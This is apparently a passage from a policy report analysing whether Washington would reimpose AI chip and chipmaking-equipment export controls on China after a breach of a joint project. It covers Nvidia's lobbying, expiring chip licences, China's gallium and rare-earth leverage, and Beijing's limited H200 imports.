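In the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security issues with the H20. It claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that the company's chips had no kill switches, spyware or back doors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

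Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that nobody should add such features. The company wrote that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a government back door, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the back door made users trust it less. Nvidia compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It did not object to monitoring software that customers chose to install and could control.

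An expiring licence would differ from the Clipper Chip in some ways. The buyer would know about it and agree to it, and the regulator would not need access to the owner's data. In Petrie's 2025 design, the main type of security block contains only a public key, so it holds no secret for a hacker to steal. Software experts have also said that Nvidia could add location checks without making its products less secure, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

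Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the signing key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. A broken network connection could also interrupt renewals, so he recommends that licences last long enough, perhaps several days, for someone to restore the connection or deliver new licences another way. Longer licences would make accidental shutdowns less likely, but would also let a defector run its chips for longer.

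A government could also withhold renewals when China had done nothing wrong, for example to gain leverage in a trade dispute. Several governments could share the signing power to make this harder. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all had to sign each renewal, any one of them could stop China's chips, much as any one government could bring back the UN sanctions on Iran. If two of the three signatures were enough, no government could stop the chips alone, but any two could keep them running after a breach. China would have reason to distrust either arrangement if it had no say in renewals.

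Chinese engineers would presumably want to inspect the design for hidden surveillance before accepting it, and the inspection could help them find ways to break the lock. A lock that stayed secure even after China had studied it would largely solve this problem, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one that could withstand an attack by a state.

### Chips without a lock

An expiring licence could control only the chips that had it. Petrie's firmware version could in principle work on chips already sold, but the chips' owners would have to install it. The US could make installation a condition of buying more chips, and ask for signed reports from the old chips confirming that they could no longer run the earlier firmware. It would have to do this while China still wanted to buy, because after a breach the US would have no new chips to offer in return.

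Many of the chips already in China would remain outside the system. ChinaTalk's median estimates for April 2026 imply that only about a quarter of the AI computing capacity in China came from legally imported foreign chips. The rest came from Chinese-made chips, which Nvidia cannot update, and smuggled ones, whose owners would be unlikely to report them.

Timing is also a problem for new chips. If export controls were eased before the more secure hardware was ready, China could receive two to four years' worth of chips with only a firmware lock, or no lock at all. The other members could wait for the hardware, or start by renting China computing power in data centres outside China, which needs no lock in the chip.

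## Would Washington reimpose controls that cost its own companies sales?

Officials in Washington would have to choose to close a large market to American companies, whether BIS revoked export licences or a regulator let chip licences lapse. Several years of relaxed controls would make that choice harder. The few companies selling China the restricted goods would know how much revenue they stood to lose. The benefit of a cutoff, a lower risk of some future harm, would be spread over everyone in the United States and its allies, few of whom would lobby for it.

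Lobbying is also cheap compared with the sales it protects. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting one of his bills in 2025, according to Eastland. Even in the quarter to 25 October 2026, a poor one for its Chinese business, Nvidia sold that much to China every five hours.

### How much do the suppliers depend on China?

China once supplied 13% of Nvidia's revenue, and Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced chips, according to ARY News' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that this share has effectively fallen to zero. He estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. Nvidia's sales there were $2.4 billion in the October quarter, which would come to just under $10 billion over a year, or about a fifth of his estimate.

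The five largest toolmakers have more to lose, since China provided 39% of their revenue in 2024, though ASML expects only about 20% of its revenue to come from China in 2026.

A company loses less from a cutoff if it can sell the same goods elsewhere. If China had been fully cut off in 2024 and the five toolmakers had found other buyers for half of what they sold there, they would have lost about a fifth of their revenue. With no other buyers, they would have lost nearly two-fifths. Nvidia would have lost about 6% of its revenue in the first case and 13%, its entire share from China, in the second.

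The suppliers do not all want the same controls. *Back to the Future*, a 2025 analysis by Rhodium Group, which researches China's economy, points out that Nvidia has reason to favor keeping controls on chipmaking equipment, because they limit how many chips Huawei can make. The equipment makers argue that these controls help their Chinese rivals, such as Naura. Nvidia might therefore not object if the United States reimposed only the equipment controls after a breach, but all the suppliers would have a reason to resist if it reimposed every control at once.

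### How Nvidia got back into China

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025, four days before Nvidia announced that it expected to resume H20 sales to China. Rhodium Group attributes the reversal to both Nvidia's persuasion and Chinese pressure over minerals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that allowing the H20 sales was a concession in return for rare earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such trade.

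Lutnick also made a security argument for the sales. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which would leave Huawei with fewer customers. After a Chinese breach, companies could make the same argument, that a cutoff would give Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. Rhodium Group was sceptical, because Beijing wanted to end its dependence on American chips even if it could buy them.

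Huang discussed the H200 with Trump shortly before Trump approved its sale in December 2025. Lutnick and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, supported the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. Nvidia had also wanted to sell China a weaker version of its Blackwell chip, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials had blocked that.

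Around the same time, congressional negotiators dropped Banks's bill, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies a chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could send them to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support.

Nvidia then tried to loosen the terms of the H200 licences. In January 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, told more than a dozen officials on a call that he was meeting with Trump and Huang. "He wants this to go fast," Teter said, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The officials wanted chip sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping, which Teter called a deal-killer. They also wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, a threshold Nvidia asked them to raise to tens of thousands. BIS replied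 that agencies routinely discuss licence terms with companies, and that the State, Defense and Energy departments also approve the final versions.

Approvals came slowly despite the pressure. In February a Commerce official told a House committee that, as far as he knew, the department had not yet approved any H200 sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. By mid-May Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese buyers. The several departments that review each licence can slow the easing of controls even when the president supports it, but they can also slow any move to reimpose them.

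### The government's share of the sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and suggested extending it to other industries (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). For the H200, the government raised its share to 25% and collected it as a tariff, so Nvidia had to ship the chips through the United States.

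If the tariff applied to all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in the October quarter, the government received about $600 million. If Nvidia had the whole $50 billion market that Huang described, the government would collect $12.5 billion a year. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly $7 trillion in federal spending, so the lost revenue alone is unlikely to stop a president from responding to a serious breach.

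The precedent may do more harm than the money. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, warned that putting a price on security concerns would lead China and American allies to believe that US principles were negotiable. Officials who already opposed a cutoff could also cite the lost revenue.

Routing chips bound for China through the United States could make it easier to reimpose controls, because customs officers could hold any chips still in the country when China left the project. If suppliers shipped directly from Asian factories, the US government would have to rely on companies and foreign governments to stop the shipments.

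### Six months of delay

Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China three times in 2026, in May, in August and on 5 November. Each time Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, resisted, according to Axios's unnamed sources, whose account appears in Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*

At the November meeting, Bessent, Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted to act. Lutnick warned that acting would start a trade war with China. Trump sided with the others, but after they left the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to come back with more options. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

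Bessent also made the main complaint in public, so it does not rest only on unnamed officials, who have reasons to blame the other side in a quarrel. On 13 November he said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). He also said that Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips better than the H100. Yet BIS had licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s, which are better.

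The rule on rented computing came out three days later, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. It also required licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, about six months after Trump first approved action. If China were importing 500,000 chips a year under a joint project, a six-month delay would let it receive another 250,000.

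The Commerce Department has a conflict of interest because it both promotes and controls American exports. Lutnick's critics got around his resistance only after the Megaspeed affair became a public scandal. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), The New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. The rule is therefore weak evidence of how fast Washington would respond to a breach that attracted less attention.

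### What did the November rule cost Nvidia?

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that it would not affect total revenue, because the company had a backlog of orders for its advanced chips, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Both could be right about the customers affected by the rule, because if Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, it can sell the chips meant for those data centres to someone else.

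Kress gave no reason for Nvidia's decision to stop shipping Hopper chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing had already refused to let most of them in, so the decision is poor evidence that an American company would willingly give up strong sales in China. On 4 December, Eastland said the sales were still stopped.

The April 2025 restriction on the H20 hurt Nvidia more than a restriction on a standard chip would have, because the company had designed the H20 for China and buyers elsewhere could get better chips. If a joint project licensed only standard chips that other customers also wanted, Nvidia would lose less from a cutoff and have less reason to fight it.

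During a shortage, some American companies would also have a direct commercial reason to support reimposing controls, because they could buy the chips meant for China. Most of the people protected by the controls would not have such a reason. The Gain AI Act would have given these American buyers first claim on the chips.

Chinese orders would be much harder to replace, however, once the shortage ended, whether because factories caught up with demand or because Western companies cut their spending on data centres. Toolmakers face a similar risk whenever chipmakers outside China stop building fabs. A country considering defection could wait for such a slump, when American suppliers would lobby hardest against losing it as a customer.

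### The president and Nvidia

Huang resigned on 12 November. Five days later, the chairman of Nvidia's board said the board did not intend to reinstate him. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman 2026), Trump phoned Huang twice while he was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

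HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Trump and Vance intervened partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight AI models. Anyone can download and run these models, which increases demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day he returned, and the wider stock market rose with them, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). A president worried about investors' savings would have a reason to protect the company even without lobbying.

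Huang had also donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, as he told the Senate in December. Representative Gregory Meeks says the gift came months before the H200 approval, but this timing does not prove that the gift influenced the decision.

Huang's friendship with Trump did not stop the controls. On the day Huang returned to China, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*. Trump has never approved sales of Blackwell chips to China, although Nvidia asked for permission. But Nvidia's influence with the president has won it permission to sell older chips, and its lobbying has helped stop or delay some new restrictions.

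### Would Congress force the president's hand?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

They might find those votes on chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The version due to go into the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs that committee, said at Huang's hearing that the door to such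 sales must be locked and the key thrown away. Elizabeth Warren, the Democrat who is expected to succeed him in January, supports the act too. Their committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not testify voluntarily on 17 December.

Trump would find it hard to veto the chip measures because they are in a defence bill that he needs. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says that Trump wants more defence spending and would have to sign almost anything in the bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions. The three export measures have survived the negotiations with few changes, whereas the Gain AI Act was dropped in 2025.

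The toolmakers did better. Eastland reports that the MATCH Act kept the softer rule on servicing. After a breach, the administration could refuse to license servicing in China, or the toolmakers could persuade it to keep granting licences.

Members of Congress have also learned to doubt what companies tell them about the cost of controls. Semafor reported that in 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff it could not build a way to locate its chips without entirely new technology. That December, the company confirmed it had built one. Even so, Nvidia has opposed legislation that would make location checks compulsory.

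Congress is voting on these measures after Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China. The vote would be harder after four years of relief from the controls, because by then the companies would have built factories, hired staff and promised profits based on Chinese orders. Members who now want to block sales to China might then have constituents whose jobs depended on those sales.

### When would lost sales prevent a cutoff?

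Washington would probably reimpose controls quickly if China openly withdrew during a chip shortage. It would not have to prove a breach, Nvidia could sell its chips to other customers, and American buyers would welcome the extra supply. A president who wanted to keep selling to China would also have to defend that decision to a Congress that has recently wanted stricter controls than the White House has.

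A concealed violation during a slump would be much harder to punish. Inspectors might disagree about what they found, the toolmakers might be unable to replace a large part of their revenue, and the president might still hope to save the agreement. In November, Lutnick could not persuade Trump to reject controls, but his department had already delayed them for months. Companies with fewer buyers outside China would press for a similar delay, and officials could justify it by asking for better evidence.

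Lost sales could also shorten a cutoff. Reagan ended the grain embargo less than sixteen months after it began, and a ban on selling chips to China would need to last a year or two to do much damage to China's position in frontier AI. Nvidia and the toolmakers would only have to persuade one administration to reopen the trade before then.

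## Could China's mineral controls deter the United States?

China could respond to a chip cutoff by withholding minerals that American factories struggle to buy elsewhere. Carmakers and weapons makers would then join Nvidia and the chip toolmakers in asking Washington to lift the controls, and a president who expected this might not reimpose them. Beijing has used or threatened mineral controls several times since December 2024, and Washington sometimes gave way and sometimes went ahead regardless.

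### What China controls

China's control is strongest over gallium, a metal that refiners recover mainly while processing aluminium ore. Chinese companies produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary (Schnebele, 2026). Gallium compounds are used in circuits for telecommunications, high-performance computers and weapons, and gallium has no effective substitute in many military uses. The United States has not produced primary gallium since 1987.

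Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in strong permanent magnets for electric motors and weapons. Adding dysprosium or terbium, two of the "heavy" rare earths, keeps the magnets working at high temperatures. Yttrium helps protect turbine blades in aircraft engines and gas power plants.

The table's graphite and antimony figures are US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Its rare earth figures come from *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy supply.

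| Material | Examples of use | China's share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallium | Circuits for telecommunications and weapons | 99% of primary metal |
| Germanium | Infrared lenses, optical fibre | Largest producer, but USGS gives no share |
| Antimony | Ammunition, flame retardants | 36% of mining |
| Natural graphite | Battery electrodes | About 80% |
| Magnet rare earths | Motors in cars and weapons | About 60% of mining, over 90% of refining, almost 95% of finished magnets |

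China gives up very little income when it stops these exports. US imports of gallium metal in 2025 were worth about $15 million, an amount Nvidia earned in China about every 14 hours in the October 2026 quarter. Manufacturers could afford to pay far more. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) calculates that a tripling of rare earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Carmakers are in danger of having to stop production because they cannot get the magnets at any price.

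### The bargains of 2025

China began licensing gallium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, after BIS restricted chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, China's Commerce Ministry in principle barred all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The United States still kept its December controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and restricted Nvidia's H20 that April.

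The ban may have failed partly because it did not stop the trade. American imports of gallium metal rose from 11,000 kilograms in 2024 to an estimated 25,000 in 2025, though the ban was in force until November. The average price rose by about a third. Schnebele does not break down the 2025 imports by country, but the largest suppliers in the four years before were Canada and Japan, neither of which makes much primary gallium. Some of the gallium they sold was probably recycled, and some probably came from China.

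China's next control was more effective. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most countries, Beijing required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Some carmakers had to cut or temporarily halt production, according to IEA (2026).

In May the United States imposed its licence requirement on chip-design software. Siemens, Synopsys and Cadence together had over 70% of the world market, and China provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's. Jacobs's *US lifts chip design software export ban to China* reported that the United States lifted the requirement in July in exchange for China's agreement to approve rare earth exports faster.

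Each side could claim that its own restriction had worked. China had made the United States withdraw an export control, but only one introduced during the same dispute. The older US restrictions on chipmaking equipment and the best AI chips stayed in place. American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the United States had also let Nvidia resume H20 sales in exchange for rare earths.

The cycle repeated in the autumn, after BIS's Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September. In October, China added five more rare earths to its controls and extended the controls to some goods made abroad. Factories in any country would have needed a Chinese licence to export magnets that contained even traces of Chinese heavy rare earths or were made with Chinese technology. Pitts (2026) compares this to the American foreign direct product rule. The IEA estimates that the full controls could put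 $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of the cars, electronics and other goods that depend on these inputs, so actual losses would probably be much smaller.

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce at the end of October. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, and China suspended both the October controls and the December 2024 ban. This was the best result China has had from its mineral controls. BIS had written the rule to close a gap in the Entity List, and suspended it within six weeks.

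China kept more of its own controls than Washington suggested. The American government said new general licences would effectively end the April restrictions. However, USGS's *Yttrium* (2026) reports that those restrictions were still in force in December 2025 and that only selected exporters had received the licences. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that China also still requires ordinary licences for gallium and the other minerals covered by the suspended ban, and forbids sales to American military users.

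### Why did Beijing hold back in November 2026?

On 16 November 2026 BIS released its rule on rented computing. The next day China's Commerce Ministry said that it would take countermeasures "if the US persists" (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The ministry could have retaliated simply by not renewing its suspension of the gallium ban, which was due to expire on 27 November.

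Instead, on 24 November, the ministry extended that suspension to 27 January 2027. It had also extended the pause on the October 2025 rare earth controls to 10 January, but it made that decision on 9 November, a week before the chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). So only the gallium decision shows how Beijing reacted to the rule.

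The mineral threat may have helped delay the American measures, since Lutnick had argued that they would start a trade war. But fear of Chinese retaliation did not stop the rule once other officials won the argument.

Beijing had been more willing to retaliate earlier in the year, though on a small scale. In June, after the Pentagon added more firms to its list of Chinese military companies, China barred exporters from sending dual-use goods to ten American companies. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) reports that the ten included the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and calls the move largely symbolic. In August, Beijing tightened export controls on drones and opened a security review of imported printers, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

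Several explanations for Beijing's restraint in November could all be true. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group told AFP that Xi has a strong incentive to keep relations stable until the Communist Party congress in October 2027 (*China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs*, The Standard, 2026). Beijing may also have seen Trump as its best protection against the rest of his administration. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, made that argument after the Shenzhen summit in a syndicated article that NDTV republished. Trump's help in getting Jensen Huang reinstated on 23 November would have strengthened that argument.

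Chinese researchers gave a less friendly explanation in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, who works at a Commerce Ministry institute, said China was being patient while Washington decided what to do, and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip restrictions go further.

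If Zhou is right, the timing is awkward for Beijing. Foreign data centres with Chinese customers have until 17 February to obtain American licences, but the gallium suspension runs out three weeks earlier. China will have to decide whether to renew it again before it knows how strictly BIS will enforce the rule.

Beijing had restored neither of the suspended mineral controls by 4 December, despite further provocation. On 25 November the United States announced a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which could rise to 40%. Five days later China's Commerce Ministry announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots and their components, according to Martin in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. The ministry cited national security, so it is unclear whether it was responding to the United States.

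China can also reduce supplies without announcing it, by approving export licences slowly. Its magnet exports to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August 2026, 20% less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The drop could reflect deliberate delay or ordinary fluctuation, and one month's figure is not enough to tell which.

### How long would the leverage last?

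Rerouting trade through other countries is the quickest way around a mineral embargo and can take as little as a few months. It worked well enough for gallium in 2025 because the amounts were small enough for traders to hide or relabel easily. American manufacturers reported using about 19,000 kilograms that year, or 2% of world production.

It has worked much less well for heavy rare earths. At the end of September 2026, dysprosium oxide cost about 16 times as much in Europe as in China, up from about seven times at the end of June, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). Yttrium cost about 125 times as much, according to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*. If traders could easily get these metals out of China, they would have bought them there and sold them in Europe until the price gaps narrowed.

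Stockpiles could cover a longer interruption, but governments have to build them while China is still selling. American gallium users held 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, enough for about 65 days. The US government had no stockpile of heavy rare earths in early 2026, according to USGS's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). Money is not the main obstacle, since the IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for all countries outside the dominant supplier would have a net cost of under $900 million a year. If China sold freely during a joint project, the other members could build stockpiles of minerals, much as Chinese companies could stockpile chips. Beijing could limit this by licensing only as much as each factory normally uses.

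Replacing Chinese production will take years, and the main difficulty is processing. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, second only to China's 270,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. But it lacks the plants to separate heavy rare earths. The Australian company Lynas plans to start making yttrium in Malaysia in 2028. Refineries outside the leading countries cost from 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for a key process for improving rare earth magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

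The IEA expects these gaps to persist. By 2035, existing and announced refineries in other regions could process about two-thirds of the rare earths expected to be mined there, and planned magnet factories would cover only a third. Gallium should be easier, because one or two plants could meet American demand. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the Pentagon has given $29.9 million towards a demonstration plant in Louisiana. Commercial production there is probably several years away.

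Some manufacturers can redesign their products to use other materials. For example, silicon-germanium already replaces gallium arsenide in some circuits. A phone maker might make this switch for its next model, but a missile maker would have to test and certify the new part, which would probably take years.

The US defence industry still seems to depend on Chinese rare earths. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon may not buy the main types of rare earth magnet if any of the material comes from China. Contractors warned that they could not deliver missiles, ammunition and engines under that rule, and the Pentagon has told them it will make exceptions where necessary, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Interfax on 4 December.

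Each time China restricts mineral exports, it also encourages buyers to find other suppliers. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion in public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, though they have spent only part of it. Several years of good relations could discourage the search for other suppliers, because new refineries struggle to compete once cheap Chinese metal is available again. If a joint project began soon and broke down after four years, China would probably have lost much of its power over gallium but kept most of its power over heavy rare earths and magnets.

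### A snapback on each side

China's suspended mineral controls, like BIS's Affiliates Rule, will return on a set date unless officials act. Each government has renewed its suspension for only about two months at a time. If the United States reimposed chip controls after a Chinese breach, Beijing could restore its mineral controls within days, without writing new ones.

China's mineral controls would probably hurt American factories before US chip controls hurt China's AI companies. Washington agreed to lift the software restriction about three months after China imposed its rare earth controls in April 2025. A ban on new chips would take a year or two to do much damage to China's position in frontier AI. The United States would therefore need at least a year's supply of the scarcest materials in storage, or another source for them, to keep its controls in place long enough to work.

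The threat of mineral controls would probably deter Washington most after a minor or disputed breach, when a president might doubt that chip controls were worth the closure of car factories. A president who believed that China was secretly building a dangerous AI system would have a much stronger reason to accept the closures. The disputes since 2024 don't show how much stronger, because none of the American controls involved were a response to that kind of danger.

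Beijing could also pressure the companies that would have to carry out the cutoff. New decrees from China's State Council let the authorities seize the Chinese assets of multinationals that comply with certain foreign export controls, according to the American government advisory that Martin describes. ASML and the other toolmakers would have more to lose if they had opened service centres and warehouses in China during the years of relief.

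Japan may be more exposed than the United States. It is the largest consumer of dysprosium and terbium outside China, and Chinese customs data showed no exports of either oxide to Japan in 2026, according to Investing News Network. China's yttrium oxide shipments to Japan fell from 51,000 kilograms in September 2025 to 4,000 a year later. Reimposing controls on chipmaking equipment would require Japan's cooperation, since Tokyo Electron could otherwise keep supplying and servicing Chinese fabs. China could offer to resume mineral exports to Japan if the Japanese government let the company continue that business.

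## Would China accept relief that can be withdrawn?

Any arrangement that lets the United States cut off chips quickly after a Chinese breach also lets it cut them off when China has done nothing wrong. China saw the United States leave the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though inspectors had not found Iran in breach. China would have to decide how much a supply of chips is worth if an American president could end it at any time.

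The risk of withdrawal can greatly reduce the value of the relief. As an invented example, suppose the relief is worth 100 to China in each of four years, and at the start of every year there is a one-in-four chance that Washington ends it for its own reasons. On average, China gets about 205 instead of 400, and it has a 68% chance of losing the supply within the four years. If the harm from a cutoff would be greater than 300, perhaps because China's own chipmakers had lost customers in the meantime, China would do better to refuse the relief.

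China's doubt about whether Washington will keep supplying chips also weakens the threat to reimpose controls. If China were sure of its supply, it would give up 400 by defecting at the start, but only about 205 if it expected Washington to be unreliable. The other members therefore have their own reasons to convince Beijing that it will keep receiving chips as long as it complies.

Events in November 2026 did not help the case for China accepting relief that can be withdrawn. Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments had little effect on China because Beijing was already turning most of the chips away. BIS's rule on rented computing was more serious. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from a consensus between the US and Chinese presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not specify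 what the presidents had agreed about chips, so its claim is hard to check.

In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the rule on US domestic political pressure and "departmental power struggles". Global Times is state media, but American accounts of the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick are broadly similar. If Chen is right, good behaviour by China would not have prevented the rule. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told The Straits Times that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of individual American executives, however influential.

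### How China handled the H200

China's reaction to Washington's offer of H200s gives some idea of whether it would accept relief that can be withdrawn, because the United States could revoke the licences at any time. For months Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chips. In May 2026 Nvidia's Colette Kress said the company did not know whether China would allow any imports.

In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, relayed in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it needed and why, and the total might be under 200,000. According to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), they also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese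 chips for inference and buy H200s for training.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Moon (2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). The American licences allowed up to 100,000 per company. Each purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency (Goel, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*). Companies could use further chips in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, but the city has limited data-centre space and power.

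By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Even if all of the roughly ten companies with American approval had received that many, the total would have been only about 100,000. Some of the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong may still have belonged to Nvidia, which in August held about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers. That might explain why Nvidia's reported sales to China were so small compared with the stockpile.

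Chinese companies badly wanted these chips. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

### Why turn chips away?

Fear of a sudden cutoff is a poor explanation for why China didn't let in all 600,000 chips at once. Chips keep working after their supplier leaves, so a government worried mainly about losing access would have let them all in while they were available.

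Beijing may have been more worried about becoming dependent slowly, as Chinese engineers write programs for Nvidia's software and then find it expensive to switch. Huang and Lutnick had encouraged this worry by defending the sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology.

Support for Chinese chipmakers explains more of the details. Chinese officials let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. But those suppliers could hardly meet their existing orders. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in late 2026, so more H200s would probably not have reduced Huawei's sales much that year. Beijing was more likely protecting the market that Chinese chipmakers would need once they could make more chips.

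Chinese officials have also called American chips a cybersecurity risk, and earlier accused Nvidia of building back doors into its chips. Their suspicion may be sincere, but they still let ByteDance and Tencent import the chips. They may have kept the numbers small as a precaution.

China could also have been bargaining for a better chip. The H200 is at least two generations behind Nvidia's best, and turning it down might persuade Washington to offer a Blackwell. The evidence for this is thin. In July an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, said only that China wanted mutual benefit and opposed the "weaponisation" of technology.

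Hong Kong was a convenient place to keep the chips, whichever of these motives mattered most. Chips stored there do not compete with Huawei's on the mainland, and American rules already treat them as having reached China. If the United States ended all sales, Beijing could within days let the chips owned by Chinese companies into the mainland.

### Exchanging hostages

Bargaining theorists distinguish a threat to punish a partner that cheats from a promise to keep one's side of the deal if the partner complies. Promises are hard to believe when nobody can enforce them. A company that nobody could sue, for example, would struggle to borrow money because lenders could not force it to repay. The United States has a similar difficulty making a believable promise to keep exporting chips, because China cannot turn to any court that could order Washington to resume exports.

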